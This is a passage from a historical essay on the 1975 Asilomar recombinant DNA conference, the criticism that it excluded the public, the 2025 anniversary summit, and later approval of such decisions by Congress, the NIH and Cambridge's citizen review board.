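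The two kinds of containment are most useful together. The federal guidelines of 1976 set a standard of about one weakened bacterium in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory. Suppose that one bacterium in a million also escapes. If the barriers fail independently, about one in 100 trillion escapes and survives. A liter of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so about one liter in a hundred would produce a survivor, while a 1,000-liter industrial tank would produce about ten. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the scale of an experiment matters. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a dying bacterium first passes its plasmid to a hardier one, which is why the carrier had to be weak as well.

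Some experiments remained off limits at any level of containment then available. Berg and his co-authors asked scientists not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms or DNA that contained toxin genes. They also ruled out growing more than ten liters of any culture that could make a potentially harmful product.

Mertz's plan of 1971 shows how the rules worked. A biologist who proposed it again after Asilomar would have had to go through these steps:

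1. **Identify the DNA.** SV40 is an animal virus, and the biologist wants to copy its genes in bacteria. This calls for a moderate-risk laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets, restricted access and low air pressure.
2. **Choose the bacterium and the carrier.** Because the DNA includes the genes that cause tumors, both must have a proven inability to grow well outside the laboratory. Scientists were still developing suitable ones, so the biologist would have to wait or help to build and test them.
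3. **Consider a safer version.** If the biologist purified a piece of SV40 DNA and showed that it did not turn cells cancerous, an existing carrier would be acceptable. The work would still need a moderate-risk laboratory until safer carriers were available.
4. **Prepare the staff.** Before starting, the biologist must explain the hazards to everyone taking part and train them for emergencies. The organizers also recommended regular health checks, including blood tests.
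5. **Look for special dangers.** The biologist must decide whether anything about the experiment calls for stricter precautions than the rules suggest.

A similar experiment with toad DNA would have needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available at the time. When the pause ended, some of the experiments that had worried people most were allowed in principle, but scientists still had to wait to do them. The fifth step also left much to the judgment of the person who wanted to do the experiment.

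### Why the scientists could agree

The field was small enough for most of its leading figures to fit in one chapel. They knew one another, trained one another's students and depended on one another for enzymes and plasmids, so a scientist who broke the halt would have had trouble hiding the work or publishing the results. Agreement also came early, before Boyer founded Genentech, a company that used the technique to make drugs, in April 1976.

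Public funding gave these personal ties some force. Singer told an Academy forum in 1977 that the threat of losing support was "a powerful sanction". In early 1975 that sanction was still more a prospect than a rule in the United States, but scientists knew that they depended on public money.

Fear of liability and legislation probably mattered more at Asilomar than during the moratorium, since the lawyers spoke on the last evening of the conference, after scientists had already complied with the moratorium for seven months. The moratorium had been easy to bear because it was narrow and the planned meeting gave people reason to expect it to end soon.

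Goodwill alone had not been enough in a similar case. From 1972, Lewis shared some hybrid viruses he considered dangerous only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it. Those promises were private and had no end date, whereas the moratorium was public, temporary and backed by the best-known people in the field.

### Stopping and setting the terms for resuming

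In July 1974 Berg and his co-signers treated ignorance of the hazards as a reason to stop, but in the summary statement Berg and colleagues called only for "considerable caution" in going ahead. Singer's question to Watson about what had changed applied to the whole conference. Scientists had learned a little, as Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Berg and colleagues acknowledged in the statement that little was known about how such bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. The biologists resumed mainly because they expected to be able to contain the organisms, partly by using bacteria that were still being developed.

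Berg's decision to stop in 1971 put nobody at risk, but a laboratory that resumed the work could expose its staff and neighbors. In 1973 he had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to the virus. Nobody reported an illness, but laboratory staff may face risks from experiments they did not choose and discoveries for which they will receive no credit.

Watson had made this point himself in January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on laboratory hazards. Francis Black of Yale suggested there that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for the lives that cancer research could save. Watson replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments or with the fame of discovering a cause of cancer. By 1975 he presumably thought the danger was smaller, but if he was wrong, the same bystanders would have suffered for his mistake.

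The organizers could fairly answer that they had made people safer. Before 1974 a scientist could do most of these experiments on an open bench. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that in 1970 governments set mandatory safety rules for only a few kinds of research, such as work with radioactive materials or tumor viruses. The Asilomar rules reduced the risk compared with that earlier freedom, but increased it compared with the moratorium. The owner of a chemical plant may shut it after a scare without asking anyone, but if he later reopens it with better valves, the neighbors still have a claim to be heard on whether the valves are good enough.

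Formally, the conference was only advisory. Its organizers urged scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies wrote their own rules, and the statement could not bind anyone until the NIH adopted it. Yet the participants voted to end the pause before any public body had considered whether it should end, and in that respect they authorized themselves to resume the research. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this approach to self-regulation, more than any particular rule, is the meeting's legacy.

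The participants were authorities on cutting and joining DNA, but less so on how bacteria infect people, as Anderson's question had shown. Zinder later recalled that most early researchers in the field had very little training in microbiology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Better-trained scientists would have estimated the danger more accurately, but they could not have settled how much danger a laboratory technician or a neighbor should accept for the sake of the research. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke on the Wednesday evening, told the audience, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," and called that judgment a social decision. The scientists voted the next morning anyway, without the wider public that critics thought should have taken part.

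## Leaving the public out: the criticism of Asilomar and its defense

On Wednesday morning, before the Asilomar participants voted, somebody handed out an open letter from Science for the People, an organization of politically active scientists. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues argued that the public had to take part in the decision because molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. They wanted the moratorium to continue until several measures to involve the public were in place. Fredrickson writes that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

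Its nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists from Harvard, MIT and Boston University. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. Berg had invited him to the conference, but he did not attend. The signers knew the science about as well as the people they criticized, but disagreed with them about who had the right to decide.

Senator Edward Kennedy objected later in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. He later sponsored a bill to create a federal commission to oversee the field, but the bill died in the House of Representatives, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). One could reply that the National Academy of Sciences had asked for the scientists' advice and that an NIH committee had adopted their terms, but the Academy's members were scientists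 too. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, point out that most members of the NIH panel that wrote the later guidelines used the new techniques or planned to.

Critics of Asilomar have complained about the people its organizers left out, the questions they kept off the agenda and the outcomes they did not offer. A town council planning a road could leave the public out in the same three ways. It could meet without the residents along the route, invite them but let them discuss only noise barriers, or hear everything they had to say and then let them choose among three routes, with no chance to vote against the road.

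### The people

About 90 of the invited scientists were American and about 60 came from other countries. Fredrickson describes them all as members of molecular biology's elite, and they attended as individuals, not as representatives of organizations. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* mentions that some of them worked for companies such as Merck, General Electric and Searle. Besides the journalists, Fredrickson's list of participants includes four lawyers. It includes nobody from a labor union, environmental group or patients' organization, and nobody from Africa or Latin America.

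Laboratory workers had perhaps the clearest claim to a place at Asilomar, since an escaped organism would probably have reached them first. They had little say later, either. When the Academy held a public forum on recombinant DNA in March 1977, only one speaker represented organized workers, according to Park and Thacher. That speaker, an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union, called the federal guidelines ludicrous as protection for workers in industry.

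Sheldon Krimsky made the most detailed criticism of who took part in *Genetic Alchemy*, his 1982 history of the controversy, which Grace quotes at length. He wrote that most participants came from disciplines that stood to benefit from the research, with few from the health sciences and none representing environmental interests. The organizers could have asked professional associations in infectious disease, immunology and medical microbiology to nominate people, invited anyone to submit papers on the risks, or approached groups concerned with the environment and workplace health. Krimsky conceded that the organizers might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open, and he thought this was their main worry.

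At least one participant, Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". He had voted against the final statement.

The narrow guest list may have impaired the scientists' judgment as well as its legitimacy. Berg was struck by how often his colleagues admitted the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's experiment, thought he had been able to worry about the technique because he did not need it for his own research. "A shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work," he said. If he was right, people with nothing to gain from the research would have helped even with estimating the danger, provided they knew enough to follow the discussion.

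### The questions

Agenda-setting means choosing which questions a meeting or body may consider, which limits the answers it can reach. In his opening remarks at Asilomar, David Baltimore excluded discussion of using recombinant DNA in weapons or for genetic engineering, including the alteration of human beings. He said the subject of genetic engineering was full of values and political motives that would confuse the technical discussion. According to Krimsky, the organizers also set aside commercial applications.

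The organizers defended these limits. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and preferred to deal with the immediate problem. He and Maxine Singer wrote in 1995 that they had deliberately left out human genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because its applications were speculative and far off. In 1975 nobody knew how to repair a human gene, but biologists could put a virus gene into *E. coli* as soon as the moratorium ended.

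Still, many people had been discussing human genetic engineering before they heard of recombinant DNA. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, describes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to Berg shortly before the conference. Quade reminded him that scientists, Watson among them, had been urging the public since the early 1970s to discuss the moral, legal and political implications of genetic engineering, and asked what Berg and his conference had to say about those implications. Under the organizers' rules, the conference could not answer him. Over the next two years, fears that dangerous microbes would escape largely replaced the older worry about altering people in the American debate, although the public's part in the decisions became a major issue.

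The exclusion of weapons is harder to defend. Baltimore had worried about the military use of biology even before the new technique existed. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the Soviet Union was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA, despite an international treaty against biological weapons. Three Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their links to this program and let their colleagues keep believing that Soviet biology was far behind. According to Fredrickson, who lists five Soviet participants, their spokesman told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

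Discussing weapons would hardly have made the Soviet delegates confess. But Berg's point that biologists could not control germ warfare does not explain why they should not have discussed it. People can have a duty to warn about a danger they cannot control, as the Chicago physicists did in 1945. According to the South Seattle Emerald, a statement accompanying the final Asilomar declaration did mention biological warfare, but weakly and with large loopholes.

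Commercial use was already foreseeable, since Stanford had applied for a patent and company scientists were in the audience. Berg recalled that participants discussed making insulin and growth hormone in bacteria. They could therefore consider these products as benefits of the research, but who would own and profit from them was not on the agenda.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, later argued that treating the field's hazards as a problem of containment had turned a political question into a technical one, which the biologists could then claim to have solved. She had been one of the early public critics, raising the issue as a faculty member at the University of Michigan in 1976, when the university planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Park and Thacher describe the two-day forum that followed, which drew a continuous audience of more than 600. The faculty committees still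 approved the research almost unanimously, though more people had heard the case against it.

### The outcomes

The open letter had proposed keeping the moratorium in place while public bodies considered the matter, but the organizers never put that option to the participants. Their provisional statement dealt with how to resume the work. Brenner's show of hands came closest to a vote on whether to resume, but he had combined ending the pause with a promise of safeguards, so anyone who wanted safeguards and a longer pause could only vote against both. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch cites, describes the meeting as concerned with means, not ends.

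Park and Thacher call it a "foregone conclusion" that scientists would develop the techniques and use them widely. This fairly describes the mood, but participants could still reject particular experiments, if not the technology, and they ruled some out altogether. Few people then wanted a permanent ban on all recombinant DNA research, so it is more reasonable to criticize the organizers for not offering a delay of a few months.

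The organizers also tightly controlled what the participants could decide. One organizer, quoted by Grace, recalled that they had planned not to allow a vote on their draft "because we thought we would be voted down". As they saw it, the Academy had asked them to report on the meeting, so they could use the participants' views without being bound by them. Richard Novick, who led the working group on plasmids, wanted his group's report published in full. The organizers refused because readers might take it for a minority report. Krimsky connects the refusal with Baltimore's opening warning about a failure to agree, and thinks the organizers feared that open disagreement would invite others to take over.

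Stanley Cohen complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. His complaint shows that even prominent biologists could feel excluded from the decision. But the large majority for Brenner's proposition suggests that most participants wanted to go ahead, and a freer discussion among the same people would probably have ended much the same way.

### Hurlbut's argument about trust

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy at Arizona State University, published his criticism in the journal *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary. Many scientists admire Asilomar because they think it won the public's trust and secured the benefits of the technology at the same time. Hurlbut argues that this kind of self-regulation eventually undermines trust. His argument runs roughly like this:

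1. Scientists who regulate their own field define its risks in their own terms, as hazards that experts can assess and contain.
2. Their rules reassure the public enough that it goes along with the research, and the scientists keep their autonomy.
3. Going along is not the same as trusting. People who were worried about something else, such as who will control the technology, have not had an answer.
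4. In time these people react against the scientists who decided without them.
5. So scientists who copy Asilomar to gain the public's trust will end up losing it.

The history fits the first two steps fairly well, and the public's acquiescence was certainly brief. Fredrickson counts about five years of recriminations after the conference, but these could have had other causes. James Watson blamed the moratorium itself, which he called "a silly emotional response". He thought scientists had frightened people by talking about dangers that were probably imaginary. Popular fiction had also prepared the public for the idea of a deadly laboratory germ. The day after the conference, the *Boston Globe* ran a headline warning of an "Andromeda Strain", the lethal microbe in Michael Crichton's best-selling novel.

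If Watson was right, the critics should mostly have complained that the research was dangerous. Many did, but the open letter and Kennedy also objected to who had made the decision, which supports Hurlbut's fourth step. However, Science for the People distrusted scientific elites well before Asilomar, so the conference may have given its members a new example of something they already believed. The conference's effect on today's distrust of biotechnology is even harder to judge because most people have never heard of the meeting, although later scientists who followed its example may have spread the effect.

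Unlike the objection about legitimacy, Hurlbut's argument against Asilomar also depends on the conference's results. Even if everyone had trusted the biologists for fifty years, it would still be fair to ask what right they had to decide. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay about gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, is closer to the objection about legitimacy. It warns scientists against looking back to a mythical "Asilomar-in-memory" and asks them to rethink the relationship between science and democracy, beginning with whose vision of the future a technology serves.

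### The defense

Berg and his colleagues could say that they had not met in secret. Berg told Grace that the organizers had wanted journalists there so that the conference would not look like "a secretive meeting of scientists" handing down conclusions to everyone else. The journalists could ask questions, comment in the sessions and join the evening arguments. Brenner remembered that the Watergate scandal had made the Americans anxious to avoid any appearance of a cover-up. He cast the only vote for making reporters turn off their tape recorders whenever a speaker wanted the official recording stopped.

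The presence of reporters at Asilomar is a good answer to the charge of secrecy. It is a weaker answer to the charge of exclusion, because the reporters had no mandate to speak for the public, and the embargo kept readers from learning what the scientists were considering until the scientists had decided.

Berg and Baltimore believed that the conference succeeded because they kept it to scientific questions. One of the few participants from outside science, writing in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), agrees that the participants could reach consensus only because they focused narrowly on safety. A town meeting is a poor way to answer factual questions such as whether a laboratory strain of *E. coli* can survive in the human gut.

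But if the problem was technical, the organizers needed more people with the right expertise. Ephraim Anderson, whose question had exposed the plasmid group's inexperience, later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". A purely technical meeting would have had more people like Anderson and fewer who were waiting to resume their experiments, but even those experts could not have made what Capron had called a social decision.

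A wider meeting might also have agreed on nothing. Grace reports that scientists tried a similar approach to embryonic stem cells, and Berg said the participants talked past one another about when life begins. If the 1975 meeting had failed to reach agreement, the moratorium might have collapsed because it was voluntary, and each laboratory would then have chosen its own precautions. The best argument for the narrow agenda is that such a failure might have made the people the organizers left out less safe.

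The Asilomar conference did not have to end the moratorium itself. Krimsky thought the conference could contribute at best one part of what a policy needed. The participants could have agreed on levels of containment, as they did, and recommended that laboratories wait until a public body had decided whether those levels were good enough. Some researchers would have resented a longer wait, but public bodies could have shortened it by starting work before the conference.

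Berg had mixed views on the public's role. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes his later explanation that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This suggests the organizers wanted to keep control of the decision as well as save time. Baltimore also admitted a conflict of interest. GMWatch quotes him as saying that scientists were stuck between their self-interest and the public interest.

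The debate came anyway, and in 1977 Berg told a senator that for him and many of his colleagues the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations. He later defended the agenda, arguing that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on health risks and that others could take up the remaining issues once they were "imminent and estimable". He also thought scientists had earned a good deal of trust by raising the alarm themselves.

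By 2008 his advice had changed slightly. He wrote that scientists in publicly funded institutions should "find common cause with the wider public" about regulation as early as possible, before companies came to dominate a field. This is closer to what his critics had wanted, although scientists could also find common cause with the public by persuading people without letting them share in the decision. The advice also fits badly with leaving commercial use off the agenda in 1975, when few companies had a stake in the research.

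### The anniversary summit of 2025

Fifty years later, Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia organized a new meeting at the same conference center and tried to avoid some of these criticisms. "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" ran from February 23 to 26, 2025, and drew more than 300 people from six continents, about twice as many people as in 1975. Participants included historians as well as biologists, and 50 places went to "Next Generation Leaders". One participant, writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, was pleased to be there but noted that he was one of only a few Africans.

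The agenda was also wider. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists pathogen research, biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed to live outside the laboratory among the topics. Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting for NPR, gives the example of bacteria that would live in concrete, detect cracks and repair them. The rules of 1975 assumed that engineered organisms would stay in a laboratory. Better containment doesn't solve the problem for bacteria meant to live in bridges and buildings, and the people who use the bridges have an obvious interest in whether the bacteria are released. A purely technical agenda is therefore harder to defend for such organisms than it was for Berg's.

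Participants in the summit wrote "entreaties", or appeals, on particular subjects, and the organizers did not try to reach a single agreed statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* announced that the university's library had published 27 of them. Each needed the support of at least 10% of those attending, or roughly 30 people. An attendee from NC State University wrote that the discussions had produced no consensus, but valued them for other reasons.

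This is weak evidence that a broad meeting cannot make rules, although defenders of the original conference could cite it. The participants in 2025 had no moratorium to end and no single technique to regulate, and they had little reason to compromise under a rule that required only 10% support. Scientists in 1975 agreed partly because they could not go back to their experiments until they did.

The wider guest list did not satisfy the critics either. As the summit began, civil society groups, scientists and academics issued an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions or policy proposals it might reach. GMWatch published the statement in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), under a headline that said scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. Inf'OGM (2025), a French news service critical of genetically modified crops, complained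 that the summit was another closed meeting of selected participants, influenced by corporate interests. Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds and attended on a grant, called it an exclusive event. Even *Nature*, in *Asilomar conference took courage and foresight* (2025), praised the original organizers but argued that a similar effort today would have to include more people.

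The organizers were aware of the problem. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, quotes the historian Luis Campos on three competing accounts of the 1975 conference, one of which treats it as the work of an elite. But the organizers still chose the participants, and inviting people who are not biologists does not make them representatives of the public. The participants would have had a mandate only if a public body had appointed them or asked them for a decision.

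The summit did not need much of a mandate, however, because governments, companies and scientists are free to ignore its entreaties. The open statement was right that the participants had no authority to make policy for everyone else, but this objection applies more strongly to the 1975 conference, whose terms became interim federal rules.

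## Public approval after the fact: Congress, the NIH and Cambridge

The day after the Asilomar conference ended, a federal committee adopted the conference's provisional statement. This was approval after the fact, in which a public body endorses a choice that experts have already made. Scientists accused of authorizing themselves could then answer that a public body had agreed with them.

Public approval can later supply the authority that experts lacked when they made a decision, but only if the public body can refuse, hears advice from people other than those experts, and can reopen the question later. Suppose a plumber hired to mend a leak replaces the boiler while the homeowner is on holiday. If she decides to keep it, he now has the consent he should have asked for. But her consent means little if he has scrapped the old boiler and cannot remove the new one, if she has only his word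 that the new one is safe, or if keeping it now means giving up the right to have it removed later.

### Congress and the control of atomic energy

Congress had paid for the Manhattan Project without debating it. Once the bombs had been dropped, Congress could no longer refuse their use, but it could decide who would control atomic energy. The first proposal came from the people who had run the secret program. Two War Department lawyers drafted a bill for the Interim Committee, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, with Truman's support. The May-Johnson bill would have given most of the daily power to an administrator and a deputy, who could both be military officers. According to Gosling, the penalties for breaching security were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

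May held a single day of hearings, at which General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant defended the bill. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi, three of Stimson's four scientific advisers, found it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They had tolerated military control of their research during the war but wanted to exchange results freely in peacetime.

Szilard and other opponents lobbied members of Congress in Washington. They won the support of the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May agreed to a second day of hearings, and Szilard testified. In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown,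 TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported.

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon then spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics. Its adviser was Edward Condon, a physicist who had protested against the bill. McMahon's bill put civilians in charge of atomic energy. The House passed it by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

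Unlike the secret advice of June 1945, the scientists' lobbying could be answered by other people. Stimson had depended on officials' incomplete summaries of what the Chicago scientists thought. In October the scientists no longer had to rely on being among the few who knew about the bomb. They could speak for themselves, and Groves and Bush could contradict them. Legislators could see that physicists disagreed, and could discount their arguments for self-interest, since the bill's opponents wanted freedom for their own research.

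Congress gave the scientists only part of what they wanted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed atomic energy under five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. But it added a committee of military officers who could take their objections to the secretaries of war and the Navy, and through them to the president. The scientists had protested against ten-year prison terms for security violations, but the new law allowed the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. The Act also required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who sought access to such secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission applied these criteria to Oppenheimer in 1954.

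Congress stated in the Act that any legislation on atomic energy would need revision from time to time, and required the Commission to keep it informed. Congress rewrote the law in 1954, partly to let private companies develop nuclear power. Secrecy made it harder for the public to reopen decisions about weapons. In 1949, for example, the Commission's scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in a classified report.

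### The NIH as funder and regulator

The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 because Paul Berg and his co-signers had asked for one. This committee of scientists adopted the Asilomar terms as interim rules, then proposed a permanent version in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, put the draft before a second committee, which included specialists in law and ethics, and heard public witnesses in February 1976. The scientific committee made some changes, and Fredrickson released the guidelines on June 23. They appeared in the *Federal Register* in July.

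The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of the agency's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. In a 1977 talk printed in a U.S. House hearing record, Maxine Singer reported that researchers had willingly destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar recommendations because the new rules prohibited it.

But the NIH was also the main sponsor of the research. It could enforce the rules effectively, since it could withdraw a laboratory's money, but it also had a reason to want the work to continue, because people judge a research agency largely by the discoveries it pays for. Congress had recently broken up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Singer, who worked for the NIH, thought a principal sponsor of research was the wrong agency to enforce the rules on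 work it did not fund.

The guidelines at first applied only to scientists funded by the NIH. By March 1977, according to Singer, they covered all federally funded work. Companies could ignore them without breaking any federal rule, although many followed them. The NIH could therefore approve research on the public's behalf without being able to protect people from a careless private laboratory.

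Members of Congress proposed several bills in 1977 to close this gap. Singer called for enforceable rules for privately funded work, but many scientists objected to Senator Kennedy's plan for a separate federal commission and to letting each town write its own rules. The American Society for Microbiology led much of the lobbying. Scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids had raised the alarm about the research in 1973. Participants in the summer 1977 meeting warned Congress in an open letter that unnecessarily restrictive laws could deprive society of the research's benefits. Scientists also presented new evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy stopped pressing for his bill that autumn, and Congress never passed a general law on the subject.

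The biologists were lobbying openly, as the physicists had in 1945, and they were probably right about K-12. But many of the biologists asked Congress not to create a new public authority over their field, whereas the physicists had asked for one. When the bills failed, the NIH remained in charge of regulating research that it also paid for. Congress was also slow to get advice of its own. Thirty representatives had asked for a study of recombinant DNA in 1976. *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, the broader report that followed from the Office of Technology Assessment, did not appear until April 1981, after the NIH had relaxed its rules for most experiments.

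The public gained a larger role at the end of 1978, when the NIH first thoroughly revised its recombinant DNA guidelines. On the orders of Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, the scientific committee took in 14 new members on December 29. Six of them were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the issues. One nonscientist who joined, Ray Thornton, had chaired the 1977 House hearings as a congressman and later chaired the committee.

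From then on the committee discussed proposed changes and public comments in open session before the director decided. Most of the changes loosened the rules. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the laboratory precautions for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. By an estimate in a National Academies account, scientists worldwide had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments by then or soon after, "without, as one scientist has said, a sniffle". By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research, according to Grace.

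The strict rules may have prevented accidents, so the good safety record under them does not show that they were unnecessary. The record after the NIH relaxed them is better evidence that biologists had overestimated the danger. Relaxing the rules also showed that the agency could change its mind when the evidence changed. Nobody knows how readily it would have tightened the rules after a serious accident, when its duty to protect the public would have conflicted with its interest in the research.

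### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard University planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists thought the work too dangerous for a crowded city, and a local weekly newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for June 23, 1976. The NIH released its guidelines the same day. High school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and professors from Harvard and MIT testified before a crowded room.

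After a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. In a city of about 100,000 people, it suspended experiments that the NIH had just allowed in P3 and P4 laboratories, the two most secure of the four levels in the NIH guidelines. P3 was roughly the level that Asilomar had required for moderate risks. The council later extended the moratorium for another three months.

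The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He chose residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. In his August 6 letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. He also thought it would be hard to fill a board with scientists who had no "preconceived views", because the scientists were the ones quarreling, and he worried about letting people with an interest in the experiments control them.

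His list had nine places. Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, was to chair the board, with Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chair. The others were a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a public health nurse, a community volunteer, a physician certified in infectious disease and Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of urban policy. Krimsky later wrote the history of the recombinant DNA controversy that criticized Asilomar's narrow guest list. He had served on the kind of body he preferred, and may have been proud of it. Cambridge Day reports that the board had seven members, none of whom had done biological research.

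Sullivan asked the board to consider only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. It could hire consultants with his approval, request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, and take questions from residents. Its remit did not cover the genetic engineering of human beings, military uses or ownership of the results. The organizers of Asilomar had set much the same limits, and critics of their agenda could have objected to Sullivan's for the same reason.

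The board met twice a week for four months. Its members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They worked like a jury, listening to both sides and questioning people who disagreed. The scientists at Asilomar had started with far more knowledge of biology but met for only three and a half days.

On December 21 the board reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. On February 7, 1977, the council rejected a separate proposal from Vellucci and then voted by nine to nothing to make the board's recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes the vote. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, including private companies that no federal rule bound. It went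 beyond the federal guidelines in several ways:

- **Weakened bacteria:** every P3 experiment had to use bacteria that met EK2, the NIH standard for weakened strains. The city banned anything the NIH classified as more hazardous.
- **Testing:** laboratories had to check the purity of their bacteria and find out whether the organisms they made resisted common antibiotics.
- **Staff:** everyone needed safety training. Employers had to try to detect escaped organisms in their workers, including in the gut, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
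- **Oversight:** each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and an outside member whom the city approved. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- **Penalties:** a violation cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

Closure was a more serious penalty for Harvard than the fine, which was trivial. The conditions also gave laboratory technicians a formal role, which they had not had at Asilomar.

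### What the board shows about lay competence

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson. Wald's praise carries more weight because the board had decided against him. Singer told the Academy's forum that the report must "quiet doubts about the ability of the lay public" to deal with complex technical issues. Berg evidently still had such doubts, since he protested against lay members on the NIH committee the following year.

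The board had to understand the experts well enough to see where they disagreed, without calculating for itself how long *E. coli* survives in a drain, and then decide whether the precautions were good enough for the people who lived nearby. At Asilomar, the lawyer Alexander Capron had told the biologists that they were not competent to make that kind of decision. Park and Thacher argue that much of any estimate of benefits and risks in this field was speculative, and so depended on the values of whoever made it. Where that is true, a nurse or an engineer is at less of a disadvantage without a doctorate in biology.

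Later experience suggests that the board, the NIH and the Asilomar scientists were all too cautious, so the citizens on the board judged the facts no worse than the experts did. They may also have had a small advantage, because one member knew infectious disease, the subject on which Asilomar's plasmid group had admitted its inexperience. The members were laypeople in genetics, but calling them laypeople can make them sound less qualified than they were.

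This success may not carry over to other cases. Cambridge Day writes that the supporters of the research had both the more polished argument and the better data. Nobody can tell which of the two persuaded the board. Most biologists could also accept the board's verdict, and its members might have received much less praise for their good sense if they had rejected the research.

Cambridge was also unusual in having leading biologists on both sides of the question near city hall who were willing to spend evenings explaining plasmids to strangers. The council dealt with a few identifiable laboratories, which it could inspect and close. It had no power over the same experiments across the river in Boston. An organism that escaped from Harvard could have spread to neighboring towns, whose residents had no more say in the board's decision than Cambridge residents had had at Asilomar. No one could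 have set up such a board in 1945, because its members could not have heard the evidence.

### How far the approvals supplied authority

| Public body | Could it refuse? | Did it hear other advice? | Could it reopen the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1945–1946 | It could reject the May-Johnson bill, but the bombings had already happened. | Yes, once protests had produced a second hearing. | Yes. It revised the law in 1954, though secrecy limited public debate about weapons. |
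| NIH, 1975–1980 | Yes, for work it funded. It banned some experiments that Asilomar had allowed, but it wanted the research to succeed. | Some from 1976. Nonscientists gained a larger role on the main committee at the end of 1978. | Yes, and it mostly relaxed the rules. |
| Cambridge, 1976–1977 | Yes, within the city. It halted the work for months. | Yes, from both sides and at length. | Yes. It returned to the subject in 1980 and amended the ordinance in 1993. |

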